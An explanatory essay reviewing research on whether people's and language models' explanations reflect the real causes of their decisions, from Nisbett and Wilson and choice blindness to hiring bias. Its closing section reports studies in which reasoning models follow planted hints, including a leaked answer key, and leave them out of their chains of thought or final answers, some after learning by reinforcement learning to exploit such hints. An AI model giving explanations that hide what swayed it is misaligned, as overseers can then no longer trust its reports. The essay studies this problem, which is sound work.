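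These correlations are less solid than they look because each compares average reports with average effects for just five facts. A single unusual fact could change a correlation a great deal, and the averages hide any individual who accurately understood her own reasoning. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) object that the evidence doesn't hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment about what the researcher expects. They also consider the similarity between participants' and observers' reports a confounded test of whether people have access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

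The theory predicts that people will explain themselves accurately when the real cause is easy to notice, seems plausible, and has few plausible rivals. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the right reason. Nisbett and Wilson apply the same idea to judgement analysis studies, in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had at least some idea of how much weight they gave each cue. They suggest that these professionals could have been recalling rules they had learned in training.

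### Reasons for choices that people never made

The stocking study showed that position affected the group's choices, but it can't show that any particular shopper's explanation was false, because someone who picked the rightmost pair might have picked the same pair wherever it was placed. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individual false explanations.

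An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid them face down and slid the chosen photograph across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

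Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Counting every swap they identified in interviews afterwards, including doubtful cases, raised the figure to at most 26%. Even when participants had unlimited time and the two faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% at the time. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have detected such a swap if someone had tried it. In computer versions, total detection rates ranged from 19% for abstract patterns to 37% for male faces. In the male-face version, eye tracking confirmed that participants had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

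Participants had little trouble explaining choices they hadn't made. Independent raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account without realising it is false. Other explanations still fitted the original face, as when a participant praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Many were too vague to classify, since praise for a nice face could apply to either photograph.

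The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that confidence and detail are poor evidence of faithfulness. When the photograph participants had chosen was swapped for another, they explained their choice as confidently and in as much detail as when it wasn't. The researchers raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm even for ordinary choices, but their results don't establish this. Participants had good reason to believe they were holding the photograph they had chosen, so looking at it was a sensible way to explain the choice. The researchers also had no independent measure of what had attracted participants to the original faces, so the experiment can't show how often people explain ordinary choices correctly.

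### When verbal reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defend verbal reports by specifying when they should work. In their model, people can report information they paid attention to, either while it is still in short-term memory or later, if they can retrieve it. An adult who adds 3 and 4 gets 7 directly from memory and has no steps to describe. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head has to hold intermediate results, such as 315 for 7 times 45, and can report them. Practice makes many processes automatic, and people can then no longer report the intermediate steps.

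Researchers should therefore ask people to think aloud while deciding, or ask them immediately afterwards about one particular decision. A participant can answer yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering anything, so the same information is much better evidence when the participant volunteers it.

Ericsson and Simon describe a dispute about card sorting to show how easily researchers can mistake a measurement problem for an unfaithful report. In the original experiment, participants put cards in the correct one of two piles about 72% of the time but stated a correct rule only 48% of the time. Guessing, rather than knowledge they couldn't state, could explain the gap. If participants knew the answer on 44% of trials and guessed on the other 56%, they would guess correctly on another 28%, for a total of 72%. When other researchers repeated the experiment and analysed it in detail,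 participants put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

Most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed used poor questions by Ericsson and Simon's standards. In one, researchers asked participants why they supposed they had taken more electric shock than average. Participants didn't know how other people had behaved, so they could only speculate. In other studies, researchers asked how participants would have reacted under different conditions, which they couldn't answer from memory because they had never experienced those conditions. Ericsson and Simon also say that researchers usually asked too late for the relevant information to remain in short-term memory.

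The complaint about timing is weak against the stocking study, because the interviewers asked for reasons as soon as people announced a choice. Nisbett and Wilson say that almost all their evidence comes from questions asked immediately after the event, often within seconds. The complaint about the questions is stronger, because the effect of position is the difference between what a shopper chose and what they would have chosen with the pairs in another order, and a shopper who saw only one order has no memory of that difference.

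*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Nisbett and Wilson suggest, for example, that shoppers may put off choosing the first items they see in case they find something better. Suppose a shopper examined the stockings from left to right, and the last pair felt smoothest. "It felt smoothest" would accurately describe her deliberation, even though the order explains why she preferred that pair.

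This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't much help someone looking for bias. The shopper's explanation would be accurate, since the feeling did affect her choice, but it would leave out the most important part, which is what caused the feeling. A recruiter might likewise report truthfully that one candidate seemed more confident, without knowing that the candidate's accent created that impression.

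### Testing people on 100 choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies of self-insight underestimated people's self-awareness because those studies assumed that nobody takes shortcuts when making decisions. Only 40% of the participants in their own research took no shortcuts.

Their participants each made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, described by features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another they were real films, and participants later had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards they reported how much each attribute had counted and whether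 they had used any of three shortcuts:

- relying on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they considered
- noting only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much

Morris and colleagues then fitted models with and without these shortcuts to each person's choices and compared the results with what the person had said. The two studies of homes differed mainly in whether everyone saw the same set of choices.

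| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, separate choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Participants who named exactly the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row matters because about half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute and could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the figures only slightly. Participants might also have done well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored, but the correlations barely changed when the researchers dropped the attributes that people had given almost no weight.

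People reported their methods less accurately than their weights. Between 35 and 47% of participants identified the right method, far more than the one in six expected from guessing, but most got at least one of the three shortcuts wrong. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted who would do well.

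Morris and colleagues tested whether participants knew anything that an outsider couldn't work out. They recruited observers, who each saw all of one participant's choices and tried to identify that person's weights and method. The observers did worse than the participants, even though only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. Their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, against 0.80 and 0.57 for the participants, and they were less likely to name the right method.

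Nisbett and Bellows found the opposite, and their observers had much weaker evidence. The participants' advantage could come from direct access to how they decided, or only from memories of past choices, which the observers lacked. The researchers think such memories are unlikely to explain all of it, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in age, race and other demographic features.

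Experts had not expected people to know their weights so well. Before revealing the results, Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, predicting 0.32 on average. But the experts were almost exactly right about methods, predicting that 36% of participants would name the correct one.

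The results also fit poorly with Ericsson and Simon's advice. Participants gave a general description after 100 choices, the kind of report Ericsson and Simon consider most suspect. But they also accept that someone who follows the same procedure throughout may simply know what it is. A person who decides early on to take whichever home has less traffic can describe that rule without remembering individual choices.

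### Reasons in people's own words

Outside the laboratory, most explanations are sentences rather than lists of weights. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) studied how people explained their choices between monetary lotteries in their own words. A participant might write that one lottery had too high a chance of paying nothing. The researchers used a language model to identify which reasons from a list fixed in advance appeared in the explanations. These reasons agreed with the participant's choice in 95% of trials.

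Agreement of this kind is necessary for faithfulness but is weak evidence of it. Someone who chose a lottery on a whim and then looked for its merits would also give reasons that fitted the choice. Many of the participants who explained why they preferred a face they had rejected also gave reasons that fitted the supposed preference.

The reasons people gave varied more between lottery problems than between people. That makes a single set of fitted weights, like the ones Morris and colleagues used, an even poorer check on the explanation of any one choice. The reasons typical of each problem also predicted choices outside the original sample about as well as established models did, so they are informative about behaviour, whether or not they caused it.

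*Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* comes closer to the conditions that Ericsson and Simon recommend. It pairs 44,038 risky choices with transcripts of people thinking aloud as they chose. Language models that analysed the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models did. The transcripts therefore contain useful information, though some of it may be fairly trivial, since people thinking aloud can reveal which option they are about to pick.

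### Why accuracy varies so much

Participants in the study of homes repeatedly saw a table of nine labelled attributes and knew to watch how they were choosing, whereas shoppers in the stocking study made one quick judgement, and nothing drew their attention to the order of the stockings. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that attributes may be harder to report when nobody lists them, as in most real decisions.

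The questions also differed. People can often say how much they cared about the size of a home because they may have done so consciously, whereas the shoppers had no memory of position affecting them.

Timing explains less of the contrast, because the shoppers explained their choices immediately and missed the cause, while the people choosing homes explained theirs only after making 100 choices and described well how much weight they gave each feature. Delay may still matter when it makes people forget a cue. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time.

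The most important difference is probably whether people regard the cause as a reason. The best evidence comes from the study of the job applicant's file, although the file contained few facts. The readers, the file and the style of question were the same for all four ratings, yet accuracy ranged from nearly perfect for intelligence to nonexistent for liking. The attributes in the studies of homes and films were all respectable reasons for choosing, unlike the position of a pair of stockings. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments made a different kind of error. Features of a face are good reasons for finding it attractive, but participants were mistaken about which face they had picked.

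Morris and colleagues did not introduce a bias in their experiments, so their high correlations don't show that people would report one. A correlation across nine attributes can be high even when a person leaves out an important one. Suppose someone's true weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for three acceptable attributes, 0.3 for a forbidden one and zero for the other five. If they report the forbidden weight as zero and the rest correctly, the correlation between their true and reported weights is still about 0.95.

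They also warn that people making social choices may prefer not to know about their biases, or may know and not want to say. As a harder test of introspection, they suggest using subtle visual cues to change how people choose in a way people wouldn't predict from common sense, then checking whether they can report the change.

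## Why do biases go missing from people's explanations?

Suppose a manager makes 100 hiring decisions. In 80 of them, she picks the candidate because they have more experience. In the other 20, she picks the candidate because they went to her old school, even though company rules forbid this. She cites experience to explain all 100 decisions. Her explanations are right 80% of the time, which looks like good self-knowledge, but they are wrong for every biased decision.

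She can score 80% without any insight into her own reasoning, because a stranger who said "experience" every time would score the same. By contrast, a colleague who makes the same decisions sometimes admits to favouritism, both when it was the real reason and when the real reason was experience.

| | Always cites experience | Sometimes admits favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 80 decisions driven by experience | 80 | 65 |
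| Right about the 20 decisions driven by favouritism | 0 | 10 |
| Right overall | 80% | 75% |

The colleague has the lower average, but only his explanations help anyone find the bias. He admits favouritism 25 times, and 10 of those admissions (40%) are true. Of the 75 times he cites experience, favouritism was at work in only 10 (13%).

The average also depends on which decisions people ask about. If rejected candidates challenge 30 of the manager's decisions, and 15 of those were biased, only half of those explanations are right. People tend to demand reasons when they suspect something is wrong, so accuracy measured on ordinary decisions is probably higher than accuracy on the explanations that matter most.

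In real decisions, a shared school may only decide between two experienced candidates, so "experience" is an incomplete reason rather than a false one. The example also doesn't show why the manager never mentions the school. She may not notice its influence, or it may make a candidate's record look better to her. She may decide which qualifications matter after seeing who has them. Or she may know that the school influenced her and choose not to say so.

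### Influences that people don't notice

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman showed participants a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, and paying for accuracy didn't reduce the gap. Psychologists call this effect of an earlier number on a later estimate anchoring.

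The participants saw the number clearly but could easily miss its effect. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), distinguish between being unaware of a piece of information and being unaware of how it affected a judgment. A diner may never register where a dish appeared on the menu, while a doctor may see every feature of a mammogram and still be mistaken about how she combined them. Anchoring resembles the doctor's case. Someone who saw 65 might explain an estimate of 45% by saying that Africa has a lot of countries. That thought may have led to the answer, but the wheel may have brought it to mind.

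*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson et al., 1996) reported that people had difficulty keeping an anchor number from influencing their estimates, even after a warning about this effect. This suggests that they couldn't tell how much the number had shifted their estimates, but it doesn't prove it, since people can be aware of an influence and still fail to resist it.

Anchoring is well established. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 psychological effects in 36 samples totalling more than 6,000 people, and anchoring was among the strongest. But the wheel experiment measured people's estimates, not their explanations, so it shows that the number influenced them but not whether they would report it. Like the stocking study, it also compares groups, so it can't show which participants the number swayed. Doctors who hear a colleague's early guess at a diagnosis may face the same problem.

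### Evidence that already looks different

A bias can also change how strong the evidence seems. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 students descriptions of two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. The researchers varied which method was paired with which finding. Students tended to judge the study that agreed with them as better, whichever method it used.

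A student who dismissed a study for its poor method may have been sincere, and the method may have been poor. But other students with the same views rated the same method more highly when it gave the result they expected. The criticism therefore did not fully explain the judgement, because it left out the effect of the result.

In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues reanalysed a large experiment by Ebersole that used the same idea. Participants read about studies comparing day care with care at home. Some studies assigned children at random, and others matched similar children statistically. Participants again rejected the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs. The effect disappeared among those who had said which method was more valid before they learned any results.

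It is harder to say whether beliefs or wishes cause this bias. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) studied people who believed that home care was better for children but expected to use day care themselves. These people favoured whichever research method made day care look fine, which suggested wishful thinking. In a larger experiment, people in the same position instead favoured the method that supported their belief in home care. Already having a child in day care, and so more reason to defend the choice, made no difference.

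If beliefs are responsible, the reasoning may be partly defensible. Someone with good grounds for expecting one result can reasonably doubt a study that finds another, just as a driver may doubt a fuel gauge that reads full after a long trip. A faithful explanation would then be "I doubt the method because I doubt the result". People who mention only the method leave out their doubt about the result, which is what a reader would most want to know.

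### Criteria chosen to fit the candidate

In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) asked people to choose between two candidates for a job in the construction industry, one with more education and the other with more experience. Some participants saw only the candidates' initials, while others saw names showing that one was a man and the other a woman. Participants also said which qualification mattered most.

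| More educated candidate | Participants who chose that candidate | Participants who ranked education first |
|---|---|---|
| Gender unknown | 76% | 48% |
| The man | 75% | 50% |
| The woman | 43% | 22% |

The share of participants who chose the more educated candidate fell by 32 percentage points when the woman, rather than the man, had more education. Leaving aside sampling error, at least 32% of participants would therefore have picked the man either way. Such a person could cite education when the man had more education and experience when he had more experience. Both are real qualifications, so a reader who saw only one explanation could not object to it.

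Across six studies, Norton and colleagues found that people inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. They call this casuistry, and say it lets people judge by gender or race while appearing unbiased to others and to themselves. The preference sometimes favoured the disadvantaged group. *The judgment bias task* (2018) describes their experiment with two fictional college applicants, in which participants favoured the Black applicant whichever set of strengths the researchers had assigned. It also points out that researchers can't measure how biased any one person is with such designs, because each participant makes one choice and different participants see different versions. They know that many of the explanations were misleading, but not which ones.

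Uhlmann and Cohen reported a similar result in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), using stereotypically male jobs such as police chief. A candidate's gender did not affect how participants rated the candidate's toughness or communication skills, but it changed how important they considered those qualities for the job, in ways that favoured men. The bias therefore affected their criteria rather than their view of the evidence. People who shifted their criteria considered themselves more objective.

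That finding has not held up well. Tierney and colleagues repeated the key parts with a much larger sample, and male evaluators favoured the female candidates. The effect was −0.13 standard deviations among male evaluators and 0.02 among female evaluators, where positive numbers mean a preference for men. Before seeing the results, 184 of 194 researchers had predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women, and their average forecast was 0.36. The candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria, but participants who thought themselves highly objective shifted them, this time in favour of women.

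The original samples were small and more than 15 years old, so the first result may have been a fluke, or attitudes may have changed since. The replication doesn't show which, but it leaves the shifting of criteria less well supported than anchoring, at least as a general account of discrimination in hiring.

### Influences that people know about and hide

Some people know what swayed them but have good reasons not to say so, such as keeping a job or avoiding a lawsuit. Researchers can test for this by making lying seem pointless. In *Current Stereotypes* (1971), Sigall and Page attached white American students to a machine that supposedly measured their true attitudes, and asked them to predict its readings. These students described Black Americans less favourably than students who answered without the machine. Roese and Jamieson (1993) reviewed 31 studies that used this kind of fake lie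 detector and found that it reliably made people's answers less socially desirable.

The machine changed what people said, so at least some of them had been holding back. But these experiments mostly concern people's general attitudes and behaviour. A person who admits to disliking a group may still not know whether that dislike determined their decision in a particular case.

People can also change the decision instead of the explanation. In the replication by Tierney and colleagues, participants who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour women, which suggests that some had guessed the purpose and wanted to avoid looking sexist. If so, an experiment on concealment may find little bias to conceal, because participants have removed it from the choices researchers see.

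An excuse makes a bias easier to act on. In *Avoidance of the Handicapped* (1979), Snyder and colleagues let people choose whether to watch a film next to a disabled person or next to someone else. Participants avoided the disabled person more often when the two seats offered different films, so that they could say they preferred one film. With the same film at both seats, choosing the other seat would have looked like avoidance. Participants may have used the excuse to look better to the experimenter, or they may have sincerely believed that they cared about the film because they wanted to think well of themselves.

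### Looking inward and finding nothing

People readily accept that biases are common but exempt themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002. When Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) studied more than 600 Americans, over 85% said they were less biased than the average American, and only one person said they were more biased. If "average" means the midpoint of the population and the sample was typical, at least 35% were wrong. People who did well on tests of decision-making were just as likely to have the blind spot as people who did badly. Chandrashekar and colleagues reproduced the basic effect in 2021.

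Pronin traces the blind spot to what she calls the introspection illusion. People judge whether others are biased by their behavior. To judge themselves, they search their own thoughts for a biased motive, find none, and conclude that they weren't biased. Pronin and Kugler tested this in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007). They had participants rate themselves and others, told them about the biases that affect such ratings, and recorded some of them thinking aloud about whether they had been biased. The participants convinced themselves that they probably hadn't been, but observers who heard the recordings weren't convinced.

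The observers had the better argument. The value of a search that finds nothing depends on how often it would have found something that was there, and the illusion is to treat a poor search as if it were a good one. Suppose favouritism affected 20 of the manager's 100 decisions. She looks inward after each decision, but her search detects favouritism in only one in ten of the biased ones. She will find nothing in 18 of the 20 biased decisions and in all 80 of the others. After a clean search, the chance that a decision was biased is therefore 18 in 98, or about 18%, barely below the initial 20%. If her search caught nine in ten biased decisions, the chance would fall to 2 in 82, or about 2%.

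Asking the manager to think harder about whether she was fair may therefore only give her another clean search to cite.

### Sincere error or concealment?

Someone who reads only the manager's explanation can't tell whether she is mistaken or lying, because "she had more experience" looks the same in both cases. A strong incentive to be honest, or a lie detector she believes works, should help distinguish the two to some extent.

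| How the bias works | What the person believes | Effect of an incentive to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person doesn't notice the influence | It made no difference | None |
| The evidence looks different | The evidence really was better | None |
| The criteria shift to fit a preference | Often, that the criteria came first | None for someone who believes this; otherwise the explanation changes |
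| The person knows about the influence and hides it | It made a difference | The explanation changes |

Another approach is to have people bet on their own future choices. If the manager knows she favours people from her old school, she should bet on picking them, even if she would never say so in an interview. If she sincerely believes she chooses by experience, she should bet on the most experienced candidates and lose money. A weakness of this approach is that a manager who has noticed the pattern in her past decisions could bet correctly without knowing what influenced any one of them.

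Getting people to commit to criteria in advance is less useful for telling whether they are sincere or dishonest about their reasons, because it would reduce the bias in both cases. It would stop a sincere person's standards from drifting and take away a dishonest person's excuse. The day-care experiment is fairly good evidence of sincerity, since few people have much to hide about which research method they prefer, but the same result in a hiring study would be ambiguous.

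The finding that people who shift their criteria appear unbiased even to themselves has a similar problem. If the evidence for it is their own reports, people hiding a preference would report the same thing.

Tierney and colleagues faced this difficulty with the men who favoured female candidates. The men might have sincerely wanted to correct for sexism, or they might have wanted to look good. Earlier research had found that men worry more than women about appearing sexist but support feminism less, so the finding that only men favoured women suggests they wanted to look good. Yet the men stopped favouring women after the researchers threatened their self-image, which we wouldn't expect if they cared only about how they looked to others. Tierney and colleagues suggest an explanation that combines the two motives, but call it highly speculative.

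Some people also fall between being unaware of a bias and hiding it. A manager may half suspect that she favours people from her old school but avoid counting how often she does it. An incentive to be honest could not make her report that number, because she doesn't know it.

### The case that people know more than this suggests

Newell and Shanks doubt that unconscious influences matter much in decision-making at all. They reviewed the main lines of evidence and found little of it convincing. Many studies, they argue, infer that people are unaware of an influence from a poor test of awareness. A good test should meet four criteria:

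- reliability: things that don't affect the decision, such as a wish to look good, shouldn't affect the answer either
- relevance: the question should be about information that actually bore on the decision
- immediacy: researchers should ask during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards
- sensitivity: people should get the same reminders when they report as they had when they decided

Relevance is the most contentious. In an example from Newell and Shanks, a diner orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy, and she thinks so because her mother once told her it was full of iron. Even if she has forgotten her mother's advice, "it's healthy" is still a correct explanation of her order. On this view, researchers who fault her for not mentioning her mother are asking about a remote cause, when she was conscious of the immediate one. Newell and Shanks make the same complaint about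 the stocking study.

Some researchers argue that people show more self-insight when asked better questions. An older study of 13 stockbrokers had found a correlation of only 0.34 between the cue weights they reported and the weights fitted from their decisions. Harries and colleagues (2000) instead tested whether general practitioners could recognise their own weights, after the doctors had made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted cue weights, one of them their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they decided. Doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. People may therefore recognise how they decide even when they can't report the weights accurately.

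The timing of the question matters too. Lagnado and colleagues (2006) had people learn to make predictions from several cues and asked them after every prediction how much they had relied on each one. Their answers correlated strongly with the weights estimated from their predictions. Asking so often could have changed how people decided. In a further experiment it didn't affect the accuracy of their predictions, but people can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Evans and colleagues (2003) asked only at the end of each task, after 40 trials without feedback. Their participants did several tasks in a session with the same cue labels, so some of their apparent ignorance may have been forgetting or confusion.

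Some of the evidence Newell and Shanks cite is less favourable to their view. In two studies by Reilly and Doherty, people recognised their own fitted weights remarkably well, yet in almost every case those weights predicted their further judgements better than the weights they stated. Newell and Shanks accept that the fitted weights seemed to capture something people couldn't express.

Several replies appeared alongside the review. In one, *Why decision making may not require awareness*, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) argue that people may be able to decide without awareness. Another, *Better tests of consciousness are needed* (2014), adds that people may know what influenced a decision without having been conscious of it at the time. Failing to show that an influence was unconscious also doesn't show that it was conscious.

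Sher and Winkielman (2014) point out that researchers usually measure awareness by what people can report. Data that suggest an unconscious influence would therefore look the same if people had processed the information normally and just couldn't report it. The difference hardly matters to anyone who relies on explanations to find bias, because the influence is missing from the explanation in both cases.

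The dispute over remote causes matters more. Like the recruiter swayed by an accent, someone could say "she seemed more capable" and meet the relevance criterion without mentioning the shared school that created the impression.

Their best evidence for self-insight also comes from cues that people were supposed to use, such as cholesterol levels and ability test scores. This evidence is a good reason to trust the manager about the 80 decisions that experience settled, but a much weaker reason to trust her about the other 20. Newell and Shanks themselves recommend that future studies draw participants' attention away from the hypothesis, instead of using tasks that encourage people to reflect on what they are doing. A study that did this, and also included a forbidden cue, questions straight after each decision and a reward for honest answers, would test both sides much more fairly.

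## What do language models say when a cue has biased their answer?

Researchers have used counterfactual tests to check whether language models' explanations mention cues that biased their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models reasoning problems along with cues that favoured one answer. The cues included a suggestion from a supposed expert and solved examples at the start of the prompt in which the correct answer was always the first option. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

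Developers have since built reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

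Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, which typically rewards them for correct answers. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' tests, this training made models only modestly more likely to acknowledge hints before the gains levelled off. When models learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. One likely explanation is that the reward depended only on the final answer, so the training did not favour an honest account of how the model reached it.

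### Repeating the hint test on 12 models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models, most of which anyone can download, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. Young counted a hint as influencing the model if the model switched to that option. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint.

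By this standard, models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56% and 81%.

| What the hint told the model | Answers that switched to the hinted option | Switches where the model acknowledged the hint |
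|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 11% | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 34% | 54% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 26% | 70% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 47% | 78% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 54% | 79% |

The sixth hint simply moved the wrong option to first place. It caused only 186 switches, too few for a useful comparison.

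Some of the switches would probably have happened without the hint. Yang and colleagues found that harmless rewording changed DeepSeek-R1's answer on 14% of medical exam questions. If the same were true here and a third of the changed answers landed on the hinted option by chance, about 5% of all answers would switch to it. That is a small share of the switches in the bottom row but over 40% of those in the top row. The acknowledgement rate for the earlier-conversation hint may therefore be low partly because the hint didn't cause some of the switches.

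In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints that influenced its answers, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were blunter, the judge counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies.

The measured acknowledgement rate depends heavily on the scoring method. A companion analysis, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compared three methods on the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when three models also judged the cases that the search had missed, while Claude Sonnet 4's judgments gave 69.7%. For the professor hint, the search plus the three models gave 97% and Sonnet 4 gave 54%. Most of that gap probably comes from chains of thought that mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The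 method also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models when scored by the search plus the three models, and seventh when scored by Sonnet 4.

All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which may make acknowledgement more likely, because a model has more to discuss when a hint contradicts its own working than when the hint agrees with it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A prejudice that agrees with the rest of the evidence may go unmentioned for the same reason.

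### What the user gets to read

The chain of thought and the final answer can give different impressions of the same decision. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the two texts separately for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted answer.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
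| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |

The final answers referred to the hint in about a third of these cases. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used hint-related words in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 final answers. Most of Qwen3.5-27B's references to the hint also appeared in its final answers.

Young suggests that models learn to leave hints out of final answers where they might look suspicious, though the experiment didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that some final answers contained little explanation of any kind, because the prompt asked models to select one answer and didn't ask them to justify it.

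The word search is also crude, because its list included common words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in a chain of thought thousands of tokens long. The true gap between the two texts is probably smaller than the table shows, although chance matches can hardly explain all 93 points.

When asked, models often confirm that they saw a hint. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed hints that appealed to the user's opinion 45.5% of the time and acknowledged them in 43.6% of responses, but when questioned afterwards they confirmed seeing them 89.1% of the time. This rules out that the models had overlooked the hints, but it doesn't show that they could tell the hints had swayed them. Likewise, the students who remembered learning the word pair "ocean-moon" didn't connect it with their choice of detergent.

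### Cues that models mention and cues they leave out

A sentence naming the answer is an unusually obvious cue. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested subtler ones, mostly on models that can interpret images. In one task, the model had to choose which of two objects, shown in coloured boxes in a photo, was closer to the camera. The cues were a written hint, asterisks around an option, a swap in the order of the options, a thicker line around one box, or a flip in the objects' positions.

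Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned these cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. But even the reasoning models mentioned written hints more often than asterisks, and cues in the text more often than cues in the image. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used newer text-only models to rerun the old test in which the first option is correct in every example. Both reasoning models and others still rarely mentioned the pattern.

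Results from two image tasks fit the suggestion that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. When models had to decide whether a bird was a land bird or a water bird, all of them sometimes said they had used the background, which is a sensible though fallible clue. When they had to decide whether a celebrity was blond, their accuracy depended on the person's gender, because blond hair is more common among the women in the dataset. Many models mentioned gender in their chains of thought, but none admitted using it to judge hair colour.

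This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people, who reported influences that count as good reasons in their culture and missed the rest. Young's results differ, since models acknowledged the stolen answer key more often than the professor. This may be because the reasonableness of a cue matters more for whether models mention it in the final answer than in the chain of thought. In Young's word search, models that followed the professor usually said so in both the chain of thought and the final answer (59%), while models that followed the stolen key usually mentioned it only in the chain of thought (63%). Young also told models to use the stolen information, which may have prompted them to discuss it.

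Balasubramanian and colleagues noticed that models sometimes reason towards one answer and then abruptly give another. In one example, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that "given these observations" the refrigerator was closer, which was the wrong answer that the cue favoured. Such switches were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so a reader could treat them as a warning sign of bias even without knowing the cue. They were rarer with visual cues, which are also the ones that models mention least.

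### Rationalisation without planted hints

The hint test is somewhat artificial, because few real questions come with leaked answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful explanations in answers to ordinary questions. They asked models to compare, for example, the locations of two places or the release dates of two films, then asked again with the order reversed. A model that answers no to both "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" has contradicted itself.

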